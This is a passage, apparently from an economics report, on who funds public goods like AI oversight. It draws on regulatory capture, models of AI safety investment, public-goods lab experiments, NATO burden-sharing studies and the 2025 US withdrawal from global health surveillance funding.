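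| Leader's market share | Accident testing it buys | Scrutiny it cancels | Scrutiny left | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 392 |
| 30% | 18 | 1.4 | 8.6 | 475 |
| 40% | 24 | 2.6 | 7.4 | 483 |
| 50% | 30 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 475 |
| 70% | 42 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 383 |

Growth in the leader's share helps at first, because raising accident testing from 6 units to 18 is a big improvement and the leader cancels little scrutiny. The two effects balance at a share of about 40%. Beyond that, the extra testing is worth less than the lost scrutiny, and above 79% the leader cancels all scrutiny.

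The 40% isn't an estimate for any real market, since nobody has measured these stakes. If the leader's loss from scrutiny rose only in proportion to its share, the net benefit would peak at a share of about 49%, and at 70% it would be 462 instead of 383. If society had no stake in scrutiny, a larger leader would always be better. People who worry mainly about accidents will therefore see more merit in a concentrated industry than people who worry about power, even if they agree on the facts.

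The case for a dominant firm is also weaker for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A disaster that does damage worth ten times the company's value costs its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it.

### Influence over the overseers

A large company can also change what public overseers do with their own money. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. George Stigler's 1971 work made capture a standard topic in economics. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Stigler treated it as a predictable outcome because voters' interests are diffuse while a large company's are concentrated.

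The imbalance between AI developers and users is the same as between American sugar growers and consumers. If a weaker audit rule saved a developer $20 million and cost two million users $20 each, the developer would lobby for it and hardly any user would take the time to oppose it, even though users together would lose twice as much as the developer gained.

Companies can capture a regulator without bribery, through officials who expect to join the industry later, through influence over which problems reach the agenda, and through expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* stresses expertise, since policymakers who know they don't understand a technology ask people who do, many of whom work for the companies in question. Market concentration makes this worse, because a regulator that can ask only one developer how a safety test works can't compare its answer with anyone else's.

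*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This complicates the idea that companies use comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material, because such comments should be full of references. However, trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did themselves, so companies may supply some of this material through them.

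The study counts citations but doesn't trace their effect on the final rules. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Their result is therefore evidence against written comments being the main channel of capture, but capture could still happen through other channels.

Customers also oversee AI vendors, but less effectively when they can't easily leave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that must show auditors a minimum level of openness before anyone will buy its AI system, and that shows only the minimum. The vendor then decides how much harm to prevent, knowing it will pay a penalty only if someone finds evidence. Customers who would find it costly to switch gain less from any evidence they uncover, so they look for less of it, and the vendor does less to prevent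 harm.

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing, and the efficient choice is to eliminate it. With high switching costs and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it only to 0.37. Making it easier for buyers to switch vendors brings it down to 0.27. Adding independent auditors brings it to zero, though the auditors in the example expose the vendor to at least the full penalty whenever harm occurs. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for convenience, but the order of the results makes sense because a vendor pays for the part of oversight that buyers check before they sign.

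### Rules that burden competitors

A dominant firm can also gain by supporting regulation. Suppose a law requires every developer to commission an audit costing $20 million a year. This is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for a competitor that takes in $100 million. If the competitor leaves the market and its customers bring the larger company more than $20 million a year in profit, the larger company comes out ahead. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. Burnat and Davidson cite Engler (2023) on how compliance costs can reinforce concentration.

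This motive can still lead to useful oversight, since the audits happen and may find real dangers. But it also affects how the oversight is designed. A dominant firm will prefer requirements with a high fixed cost, such as licences and lengthy documentation, to duties that grow with market share, such as a levy on revenue or a requirement to let customers move their data to a competitor.

Developers' public positions fit this pattern, but they also fit others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed that US federal agencies develop "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". A company might propose this because it wants taxpayers to fund the testing of models, including its competitors', or because it sincerely worries about what those models can do. Whether a company also accepts duties that would cost it more than they would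 cost its competitors is better evidence of its motives.

Developers' voluntary efforts mostly concern their own models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 describing how they plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. These frameworks are closer to the accident testing in the illustration than to scrutiny of the companies' influence.

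### A model of safety investment in the AI industry

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the most detailed recent model of why AI companies pay for safety. In the model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

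The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates an access fee with each firm.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

More training always reduces the cost of accidents, but with diminishing returns. The firms bear this cost, not the provider, although Tsoy finds similar results in a version where the provider is liable.

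The provider still invests, because a safer model is worth more to the firms and the provider can charge them for part of the added value. How much it invests depends on how much of the gain it can capture. Suppose that firms pay a flat subscription and do some training themselves, and that n units of the provider's training have the same effect as √n units of a firm's own. By Tsoy's formulas, a provider that captures half the gains from each deal then invests a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit, and one that captures 80% invests 64%. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't because each negotiates separately. This supports the argument that a stronger provider has more reason to pay for safety.

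Competition, however, leads firms to invest more in safety training than would maximise their joint profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, which benefits that firm but not the industry. With five firms selling fairly similar services (a substitutability of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and accident costs that halve when safety training doubles, each firm does about 1.5 times as much training as would be best for the industry.

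Under the same assumptions, the overall level of safety training can fall as the first few competitors arrive and rise once there are many. Each firm invests about 17% less when there are five firms than when there are two, because it has smaller profits to protect. The provider, however, invests more as the number of firms grows, because it can sell the same improvement to all of them.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces total safety training, and raises it if the standard is strict enough to matter. Larger fines for accidents raise it too. But both cut profits, so a very strict standard could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid this problem but require public money, some of which could come from taxing the companies that benefit. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation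 can reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model treating costs more simply and leaving out competition and bargaining.

The results on regulation depend on perfect enforcement. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can run a well-designed audit at a fixed administrative cost, backed by sufficiently large fines, which rules out capture and concealment. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one drive out the others. The model covers relatively minor errors that more training data can reduce and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Its main welfare measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, though an appendix considers it.

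Tsoy models product safety, not public oversight. The provider can charge for safer training because the benefit goes to firms that buy its AI model. Nobody in Tsoy's setup publishes what the provider learns about its failures, and no customer pays for an inquiry into its lobbying.

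## Laboratory experiments with one high-stake member

The models predict that the actor with the largest stake pays and the others free-ride. Experimenters can test this with real money by giving one member of a small group more to gain than the rest.

Laboratory experiments with one high-stake member usually use a public goods game. Each player gets tokens worth money and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays something to every player, whoever put it there. In the ordinary version, a player who gives a token gets back less than a token, so someone who cares only about money gives nothing, although the group would earn most if everyone gave everything. If the experimenter raises one player's return on a token above the token's value, the group becomes privileged in Olson's sense.

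Reuben and Riedl (2009), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, compared ordinary groups with "privileged" groups, which had one high-stake member. The experiment had 81 participants at the University of Amsterdam. The same three people played together anonymously for ten rounds, and each received 20 new tokens per round. In ordinary groups, each token contributed to the pot paid half a token to every member. In privileged groups, it paid 1.5 tokens to one randomly chosen member and half a token to each of the other two. All members knew one another's returns.

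Players who care only about money would give nothing in the ordinary groups. In the privileged groups the high-stake member would give 20 tokens and the others none, for a total of 20 out of a possible 60. The ordinary groups actually gave an average of 12.6 tokens per round and the privileged groups 26.0, so a high-stake member raised giving by about 13 tokens, less than the predicted 20. Giving moved closer to the prediction as the game went on, and by the last round the ordinary groups were giving almost nothing and the privileged groups 20.4.

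So privileged groups supply more, but far from enough. Their members earned 33 tokens each per round, compared with 30 if only the high-stake member had given and 50 if everyone had.

### A payer that holds back

The high-stake members gave 17 of their 20 tokens on average. Keeping any was odd, because each token they kept left them and each of the other two members half a token worse off.

Some of this could be error, but Reuben and Riedl found that for each extra token the other two members gave in one round, the high-stake member tended to give about 0.75 more in the next, before allowing for the 20-token ceiling. High-stake members seem to have held tokens back to protest against free riders, even at their own expense. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters let players fine one another directly.

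In the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, a contributor gives less when others give more. In this game the return on a token never falls, so a selfish high-stake member should give 20 tokens whatever the others do. The high-stake members instead gave more when the others gave more. The estimate comes from only eight groups, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But if real stakeholders behave this way, free riding reduces total contributions in two ways, because the free riders contribute nothing and the main payer also gives less.

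### Whether others follow

In the Amsterdam experiment, any example the large payer set had no visible effect on the other two members. They gave 4.5 tokens each, compared with 4.2 in the ordinary groups.

In the doctoral thesis *Heterogeneity and Cooperation*, Kölle (2012) repeated the design in Cologne with 138 participants and the same payoffs, and got a worse result for privileged groups. They gave 28.7 tokens per round, almost the same as the 28.6 given by ordinary groups. The high-stake member gave 6.4 tokens more than an average member of an ordinary group, but the other two each gave 3.2 fewer, which offset almost all of the increase. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary groups in Cologne gave more than twice as much as those in Amsterdam, so the other two members had more room to reduce their giving.

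The payoffs give the other two members little reason to join in. If the high-stake member gives everything and the others give nothing, all three earn 30 tokens. If all three give everything, the high-stake member earns 90 and the other two still earn 30. In an ordinary group, full giving raises everyone's earnings from 20 to 30.

Kölle also ran a version in which the strong member was more productive but valued the pot no more than the others did. Each token from this member counted as three, and every member got half the value of the pot. The strong member still received 1.5 tokens for each one given, so a selfish player in that role would give everything, as before. If only the strong member gave, that player would earn 30 and the others 50 each. If everyone gave everything, each would earn 50.

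The other two members therefore had exactly as much to gain or lose from giving as in the first version, but they gave 12.6 tokens each, up from 6.4. The strong members gave about the same in both versions. In the first version, the other two members' giving mostly enriched someone who was already doing at least as well as they were, whereas in the second it helped a member who had fallen behind them to catch up.

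In *Leading with(out) Sacrifice* (2009; published in *Economic Inquiry* in 2011), Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues varied the cost of leading. In both settings, one team member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the others. Team members cooperated more when contributing was a sacrifice for that member than when it was that member's most profitable choice.

The payer in a privileged group is dependable because it profits from paying, but that profit makes others less inclined to follow it. If a frontier developer funds safety tests that also help it sell its models, smaller companies may reasonably see the tests as marketing and feel no duty to match the spending. Kölle's findings on the productive member suggest a way round this. A developer that can test more cheaply than anyone else, and shares the results equally, might draw contributions from others even if it also gains.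 Students playing for about €17 are a weak guide to how finance ministers behave, though ministers do answer to voters, who may dislike paying for something that mainly benefits a rich company.

### Fining free riders

In 12 of their 27 groups, Reuben and Riedl added a second stage to each round. After seeing what everyone had given, each player could spend up to 10 tokens fining each of the others, and each token spent took three from the player fined. Selfish players wouldn't spend anything, so the models predict no change. Kölle added the same stage for a second set of ten rounds with the same people. The table gives the average number of tokens, out of 60, that a group of three gave per round.

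| Group | Prediction for selfish players | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, ordinary | 0 | 12.6 | 47.2 |
| Amsterdam, one member with a higher return | 20 | 26.0 | 37.1 |
| Cologne, ordinary | 0 | 28.6 | 49.6 |
| Cologne, one member with a higher return | 20 | 28.7 | 38.5 |
| Cologne, one more productive member | 20 | 41.5 | 56.6 |

Fines raised contributions in every type of group, but least in those where one member valued the pot more than the others did. In Amsterdam, these privileged groups ended up about 10 tokens behind the ordinary ones. That gap could be due to chance, since there were only six groups of each type, but there was a similar gap in Cologne. At the least, having a high-stake member was no longer an advantage.

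Two kinds of behaviour explain this. High-stake members in Amsterdam fined the others with little regard to who had given what, so those fined learned little from it. Members fined after giving nothing raised their giving only about half as much as their counterparts in ordinary groups. The other two members also fined the high-stake member, especially in early rounds, apparently just for having the better return.

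Theories in which people dislike inequality also predict a weak effect, but for a different reason. In these theories, a high-stake member won't fine the others, because more giving by them would widen the gap. But the high-stake members fined at least as much as anyone else, and the others resisted. Reuben and Riedl suggest that each side took the view of fairness that suited it.

The fines mostly helped the high-stake members. Their earnings rose from 42.0 to 52.4 tokens per round, while those of the other two fell from 28.5 to 24.2. Average earnings hardly changed. The small therefore exploit the great, as Olson described, only when the great cannot retaliate. However, individual players imposed these fines at will. A tax or levy that follows a published rule might meet less resistance, but neither experiment included one.

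Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, tested the fairness explanation more directly. They asked participants what each person ought to give when returns are unequal, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members didn't. The groups that disagreed still cooperated, so disagreements about what each member should give may matter less than Reuben and Riedl's account implies.

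### Unequal wealth

The neutrality result applies to members with different amounts of money, not different returns. Small transfers between givers should leave total contributions unchanged, but large ones can raise them.

The experiments with unequal endowments that Reuben and Riedl review had mixed results. Chan, Mestelman and colleagues found in 1996 that inequality raised giving, and in 1999 that it made no difference. Two other teams found that it lowered giving. The model predicts no effect for small transfers and a positive effect for large ones, so the negative results don't fit it.

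The division of the cost can also differ from what the theory predicts. Kölle cites a 2006 experiment by Buckley and Croson in which poorer members gave as many tokens as richer ones, and therefore a larger share of their income, whereas in the model the poorer member gives less and may give nothing. But Buckley and Croson used a game in which selfish players give nothing whatever their wealth, so all the giving they saw came from motives that the model leaves out. A proper test needs payoffs that make a selfish player want to give some tokens but not all.

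Dislike of inequality could also break neutrality. In a model by Kölle, Dirk Sliwka and Nannan Zhou, two people differ in ability and each dislikes earning more or less than the other. If they start with equal wealth, the abler one works harder for the common good and ends up worse off, and so contributes less than they otherwise would. Giving that person more wealth at the start offsets this disadvantage and raises the total supply. The less able person can gain as well, because the extra supply can outweigh the lost wealth. This assumes that the money goes to whoever can do the most good with it, which in AI oversight might be a skilled evaluator rather than the richest company.

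### When one volunteer is enough

A best-shot good, such as the explanation of an incident, needs only one volunteer to provide it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this situation a volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose that an explanation is worth 10 to each of two companies, and that producing it would cost one of them 2 and the other 8. In two equilibria, one company does the work while the other waits. In a third, both choose at random, and the low-cost company, surprisingly, volunteers less often than the high-cost one. The high-cost company earns 2 if it volunteers. If it waits, it earns 10 times the probability that the low-cost company volunteers, so it is indifferent only if that probability is 20%. By the same reasoning, the low-cost company is indifferent only if the high-cost company volunteers 80% of the time. There is therefore a 16% chance that neither company volunteers.

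In the experiments in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, one member was enough to punish a defector (somebody who had failed to cooperate). When punishing cost some members less than others, groups left it to the member for whom it cost least, without any explicit agreement, and so avoided paying for the same punishment several times. These differences in cost did at least as much to get defectors punished as people's taste for punishing or a monetary reward for it.

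This result is more encouraging about large stakeholders than the fines in Amsterdam were. When a single effort is enough and everybody can see who is best placed to make it, that member seems to end up making it. This may apply to investigating a major AI incident, but not to routine testing, where additional hours of work remain useful.

### What players know and what they can choose

Reuben and Riedl told every player what the pot was worth to each of the others. Nobody has comparable figures for governments and AI companies, and each has a reason to understate its stake so that others will pay. A group is unlikely to settle on the member with the most at stake as the one to pay if that member can hide how much it has at stake.

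The players in Amsterdam and Cologne also chose at the same time, whereas a government or major donor can announce its contribution first or wait to fill a gap. *Should Star Performers Lead or Anchor Their Teams* (Corazzini, Cotton and Longo, 2025) examines this timing in a game where one member has far more capacity than the others and the group must reach a threshold.

The pot in the Amsterdam and Cologne games also pays for only one kind of good. The high-stake member decides how much to give but not what to buy, so these experiments can't show whether a developer would pay for accident testing but neglect scrutiny of its own influence.

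*Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports five experiments in which 900 participants could contribute to either of two public goods. One paid all members equally and the other paid some more than others. When the unequal good also produced more in total, the members who gained most from it favoured it. Those who gained least mostly ignored its greater efficiency and preferred the equal one.

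A payer who gains most from the unequal good could defend choosing it as efficient, and in this case the unequal good did offer the larger total benefit. But the researchers also asked people with no stake in the outcome, who thought it more appropriate for everyone to favour the equal good, including the members who gained most from the unequal one.

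## Statistical studies of alliances, leading states and concentrated industries

Economists cannot give a country the highest stake in a group, as experimenters can with a student, so they have studied groups that already have one very large member. The main example is NATO, the military alliance that the United States, Canada and ten European countries founded in 1949. Like a published safety finding, deterrence also protects those who spend little on it.

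### Olson and Zeckhauser's test

The simplest model predicts that the largest ally pays for everything. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) allow for what each country gives up to pay for defence, and they predict only that the larger ally will devote a bigger share of its income to it. Suppose two countries are equally rich per head and have the same tastes, but one has twice as many people. If each spends 5% of its income on defence, their citizens make the same sacrifice. Another unit of defence costs both countries the same, but it is worth twice as much to the larger one because it protects twice as many people. So the larger country will want to spend more, or the smaller one less.

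To test this, they ranked 14 NATO members by national income in 1964 and by the percentage of that income spent on defence. The United States ranked first on both measures, spending 9.0% on defence, and Luxembourg ranked last on both, spending 1.7%. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49, just passing the usual test of statistical significance. For 1960, the correlation was 0.635.

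Two countries strongly affect this result. On the same 1964 figures, leaving out the United States lowers the correlation to 0.36, which is no longer statistically significant, and leaving out Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal spent 7.7% of its income on defence, but part of that went to suppressing the independence movement in Angola, which did little to protect allies such as Norway or Belgium.

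Olson and Zeckhauser found similar patterns in the United Nations and in foreign aid. Among 97 UN members, those with larger economies tended to pay a higher proportion of what the organisation asked of them (a correlation of 0.40). For foreign aid, the correlation between a donor's income and the share of that income it gave was 0.77 in one set of data and 0.44 in another, though the second figure was not quite significant with only 12 donors. Many donors favoured their former colonies, so some of their aid bought a private benefit.

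Their most useful comparison for the funding of oversight is between NATO allies' own troops and the alliance's shared pipelines and supply depots. Each ally paid the full cost of its own troops but only a negotiated percentage of the cost of each shared facility. For the shared facilities, the correlation between an ally's income and the share of income it paid was −0.54, so smaller allies tended to pay proportionally more. Norway paid seven times as large a share of its income as the United States did.

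Paying a fixed percentage of the total bill changes how much each member wants to buy. In the logarithmic example, voluntary supply was 40 of the efficient 100 units. If each actor instead pays a percentage of the bill equal to its percentage of the total stake, every actor wants 100 units. The actor with a stake of 40 pays 40%, and the smallest actors pay 1% each. The group must know everyone's stake to set these percentages, and NATO had to settle its percentages by bargaining. The facilities also stood in continental Europe and eventually became the host country's property, so private benefits explain part of the result.

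### The correlation disappears after 1966

Until the mid-1960s NATO relied on the threat of a massive American nuclear strike, which protected every ally at no extra cost. In 1967 it adopted a doctrine called flexible response, under which it would meet an attack with conventional forces first and escalate if necessary. An ally that neglected its own army now risked becoming the weak point that drew an attack.

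*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) uses this change to explain why the link between size and burden faded. In its joint-product model, defence is an impure public good, and a country free-rides less when it can get a larger share of the benefits, such as troops on its own border, only by paying.

The table combines their review with the later figures of Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*.

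| Period | NATO's main approach | Correlation between an ally's GDP and the share of it spent on defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–66 | Massive nuclear retaliation | Positive and significant |
| 1967–80 | Flexible response | Not significant, except in 1973 |
| 1981–90 | Flexible response, with larger nuclear arsenals | Slightly higher, not significant |
| 1991–99 | Peacekeeping and crisis management | Not significant; fell until 1996, then rose a little |
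| 1999–2009 | Missions outside Europe | Between −0.02 and 0.19, not significant |
| 2010 | Missions outside Europe | 0.27, not significant |

With so few countries, a correlation must reach almost 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily miss a moderate link. But the correlations for 1999 to 2009 are close to zero. When Sandler and Shimizu hold income per head constant, however, they find some evidence of the old pattern in 2004, 2005, 2006 and 2010.

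Sandler and his co-authors also compared each ally's share of NATO's spending with its share of the benefits, which they estimated by averaging its shares of NATO's GDP, population and exposed borders. The two roughly matched through the 1990s, but not after 2002. Between 1999 and 2010 the United States' share of spending rose from 55.5% to 70.4%, while its share of the benefits did not clearly rise.

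That mismatch is weaker evidence of free riding than it looks. Sandler and Shimizu acknowledge that the United States has military commitments unrelated to NATO. Their measure of benefits is also crude. It assigns Canada 17% of NATO's benefits in 1999, against 2% of the alliance's spending, largely because it counts Canada's long coastline as exposed border.

### Whether the smaller allies free-ride

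The same problem affects Olson and Zeckhauser's test. During the Cold War, the United States spent almost 7.5% of its GDP on defence, while the other allies averaged about 2.1%. But the United States had interests all over the world, so it would have spent more than Denmark even if NATO had never existed.

Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, try to avoid this problem by studying growth in military spending instead of its level. They estimate how strongly each of 12 of the smaller allies responded between 1956 and 1988 when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. An ally that fully matched either kind of growth would score 1, and they count any lower total as free riding.

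Only Portugal clearly passed the threshold, with a score of about 1.1. West Germany scored 0.6 and Norway 0.5, though one alternative version of the analysis puts West Germany above the threshold. Britain spent more than any other ally except the United States, yet it had the lowest score, −0.4. There was no relationship between an ally's size and how much it free-rode (a correlation of 0.10). Location mattered more, as allies next to the Soviet bloc free-rode much less than the others when Portugal is excluded.

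Plümper and Neumayer admit that a country would pass their test if it spent almost nothing in 1956 and then kept pace with American growth, even though it would still be leaving the United States to pay for nearly everything. Their result nonetheless fits what happens to the 1964 correlation when the United States is excluded. One very large member pays far more than the rest, but among the rest, size does little to predict who pays.

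Other researchers doubt that free riding is the right description. In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka argues that if European allies seem to free-ride today, it is because they agreed with the United States during the Cold War not to acquire nuclear weapons. On this view, the United States was paying partly for control over who had the bomb, and the Europeans gave up the option of acquiring it in return for protection.

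Evidence from outside NATO is mixed. Poliscidata's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarises a study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 that challenges the claim that small members free-ride. Elias (2017), in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, examined 144 US requests to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free-rode in 45% of cases, and their behaviour depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefits.

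### NATO since 2014

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO's members pledged to move towards spending 2% of GDP on defence within a decade. Three met that level at the time, and about two thirds did by 2024. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, they set a new target of 5% by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related needs such as infrastructure. Spain said it could meet its military commitments for much less.

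NATO estimates that in 2025 Poland, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia each spent a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States did. This is the opposite of what Olson and Zeckhauser found, although the United States still accounted for around three fifths of the alliance's total defence spending. All four countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, which fits Plümper and Neumayer's finding about location.

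Olson and Zeckhauser's model makes an exception for countries that feel gravely threatened. They may keep up their own spending when an ally spends more, because they want the extra safety more than the savings. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. But the increase since 2014 may also be a response to Donald Trump's suggestion that the United States might not defend allies that spend too little. A greater threat and the risk of losing American protection both push spending up, and the totals can't show how much each contributed.

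The Hague target also differs from the percentages for pipelines and depots because each country still pays the whole cost of any extra tank it buys. The target therefore relies on political pressure to offset the incentive to hold back on spending.

### Whether there has to be one leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger similarly argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain was no longer able to stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabilising country would have kept its markets open to imports, lent abroad in bad times and acted as lender of last resort. Political scientists developed his argument into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and orderly world economy needs one dominant state, or hegemon, to sustain it.

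Duncan Snidal replied in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can do the job of a single leader. His argument resembles Hardin's point that what matters is the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain by paying for everybody. In the logarithmic model, suppose two states with stakes of 20 each replace a leader with a stake of 40. If each acts only in its own interest, they supply 20 units in total, half of what the leader did. If they agree to act on their combined stake, they supply 40 and split the cost.

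The agreement raises each state's net benefit from 50 to about 54. But a state that contributes nothing while the other contributes its 20 units gets 60. The agreement will therefore last only if each state can see what the other does and expects to need its cooperation again.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains how institutions can provide those conditions. They make negotiation easier and inform members about who is keeping their promises. Creating such institutions is harder than maintaining them, so an arrangement that needed a dominant state at the start can survive that state's decline. For AI oversight, this would favour using a large payer's money to set up shared reporting rules and inspection rights, as well as to fund individual tests, while the payer is still willing.

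The historical evidence for all three positions is thin, because the modern world economy has had only two generally accepted leaders, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Snidal also pointed out that a leader may use its power to make smaller states pay, so stability is weak evidence of who bears the cost.

### Whether concentrated industries act together

Researchers can study many more industries than leading states. A law that raises prices or cuts taxes for a whole industry is a public good for the firms in it, though it often harms everyone else. Olson expected industries with a few large firms to be good at getting such laws. He thought this biased collective action towards the established and well-off, since consumers, the unemployed and the poor seldom organise.

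According to the UC San Diego lecture on Olson, 17 Florida plantations produce more than half of the country's sugar. If the sugar programme is worth $2.5 billion a year to growers, half of that averages about $73.5 million per plantation, enough to justify each one hiring its own lobbyists. This calculation doesn't show who actually pays for the lobbying.

Statistical studies of whether concentrated industries are more active in politics have produced mixed results. One difficulty is that a firm often lobbies for something only it will receive, such as a government contract, rather than something that benefits its whole industry. Wendy Hansen, Neil Mitchell and Jeffrey Drope make this distinction central to *The Logic of Private and Collective Action* (2005). A large firm's heavy political spending could serve either aim, and the total doesn't show which.

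Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi's *Competition and Political Organization* (2012) comes closer to separating the two. It uses data on lobbying spending by American firms and trade associations to compare how much each sector lobbied through its association with how much its firms lobbied individually. Firms tended to lobby together in sectors with low concentration and similar products, and alone in concentrated sectors with more distinctive products.

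This fits poorly with the simple view that a few large firms will cooperate because they are few. A plausible reason is that a firm with a distinctive product can seek a tariff or exemption for that product and keep most of the benefit. Frontier AI is a concentrated industry whose products differ somewhat, so its companies may likewise prefer rules that suit their own models to rules that help the whole industry. But these are correlations across sectors, most of which sell things very unlike AI models, and the firms were lobbying for favours, not paying for their own oversight.

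### Paying more and deciding more

A study that ranked governments and companies by size and by their spending on AI oversight would probably find that the large ones pay more, but it would face the same difficulty as the NATO studies. A government's tests of AI models also serve its intelligence agencies, and a developer's tests also improve its product, so heavy spending would not show that either was paying part of the others' share. A better study would test whether smaller payers cut back when the largest one spends more, as Plümper and Neumayer tried to do. Their study used 33 years of data on 12 countries, whereas AI oversight has existed in its present form for only a few years.

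The alliance studies are more informative about what large payers get for their money. Olson and Zeckhauser note that NATO's members disagreed about the right mix of nuclear and conventional defence, and that some might supply extra forces in return for more influence over policy. Allies that get the policy they want then value the alliance more and spend more on it, while those that give way do the opposite.

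The same process could make AI oversight increasingly dependent on whoever paid first. Suppose a developer funds most of the testing and steers it towards cyberattacks and biological weapons. A labour ministry that wants to know how AI affects wages would learn little from the tests and have less reason to help fund them. The developer's share of the funding would then grow, along with its say over what to test next.

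NATO's pipelines and depots suggest one way to avoid this. Under an agreed formula, the smaller allies paid more than their proportionate share for facilities that stood on their own territory and would one day belong to them. Similarly, a government or foundation that wants a say over AI oversight may have to pay for part of it, even when a richer company offers to pay for all of it.

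## The United States' withdrawal from global health surveillance

The United States, NATO's largest payer, has hinted that it might do less for its allies, but it hasn't left the alliance. It did withdraw from global health surveillance in 2025, when it stopped paying for much of the work that tracks disease, deaths and hunger in poorer countries. By late 2026 it was possible to see how much of that funding others had replaced.

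Health surveillance is the routine collection of health data, as opposed to treating patients. Its results are a public good because a laboratory that identifies a measles strain in one country warns every country the strain may reach.

### What the United States paid for

Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, pay dues based largely on the size of their economies. Governments and foundations also make voluntary contributions, most of which they earmark for particular projects. The United States gave $1.284 billion in 2022 and 2023, more than any other donor, according to WHO's *United States of America*. Newsday put the expected US contribution for 2024–25 at $958 million, nearly 15% of the budget. About $261 million of this was dues, compared with $181 million from China, the next largest payer of dues, according to Health Policy Watch's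 *If US Pulls Out of WHO, Will Other Member States Step Up?*.

The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network relied far more on one payer. WHO runs the network, which has more than 700 laboratories in over 150 countries, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had funded it since it began 25 years earlier, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The network costs only $8 million a year, for which its laboratories test about 500,000 samples and also watch for dengue, yellow fever and Ebola, according to Bloomberg's *The US Is Withdrawing From Global Health at a Dangerous Time* (2025). For influenza, the CDC mainly contributed expertise. Its Atlanta laboratories were among the few that analysed viruses from around the world to help WHO recommend strains for the next vaccine.

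The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) collect data on births, deaths and illness from households in more than 90 countries, roughly every five years. Many of these countries have no reliable register of births and deaths. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) cites an analysis in which the surveys supplied 57% of the data on young children's deaths that the UN uses for the least developed countries. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) paid for most of the programme, and an American company, ICF, ran it.

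USAID also paid for the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, or FEWS NET, which uses crop reports, market prices and satellite images to forecast hunger up to nine months ahead. The agency set it up 40 years ago to plan its own food aid, but other governments and aid groups came to rely on it.

### How the payments stopped

President Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO. He had started the same process in 2020, and the Biden administration cancelled it in 2021, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. This time he also froze foreign aid for 90 days, and his administration later dismantled USAID.

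Chase-Lubitz (2025) reported in *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* that FEWS NET went offline on 30 January. In February USAID stopped supporting the household surveys. It terminated a $236.8 million contract that should have run from 2024 to 2029, according to Jerving (2026) in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. By March the government had also decided to stop funding the measles network.

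The withdrawal from WHO took legal effect in January 2026, a year after the announcement, but the year's notice did little to protect WHO's finances. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) records that the United States immediately ended several voluntary agreements, which cost WHO $259 million it had not yet spent. WHO also concluded it was unlikely to receive the $261 million in American dues.

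### What was cut

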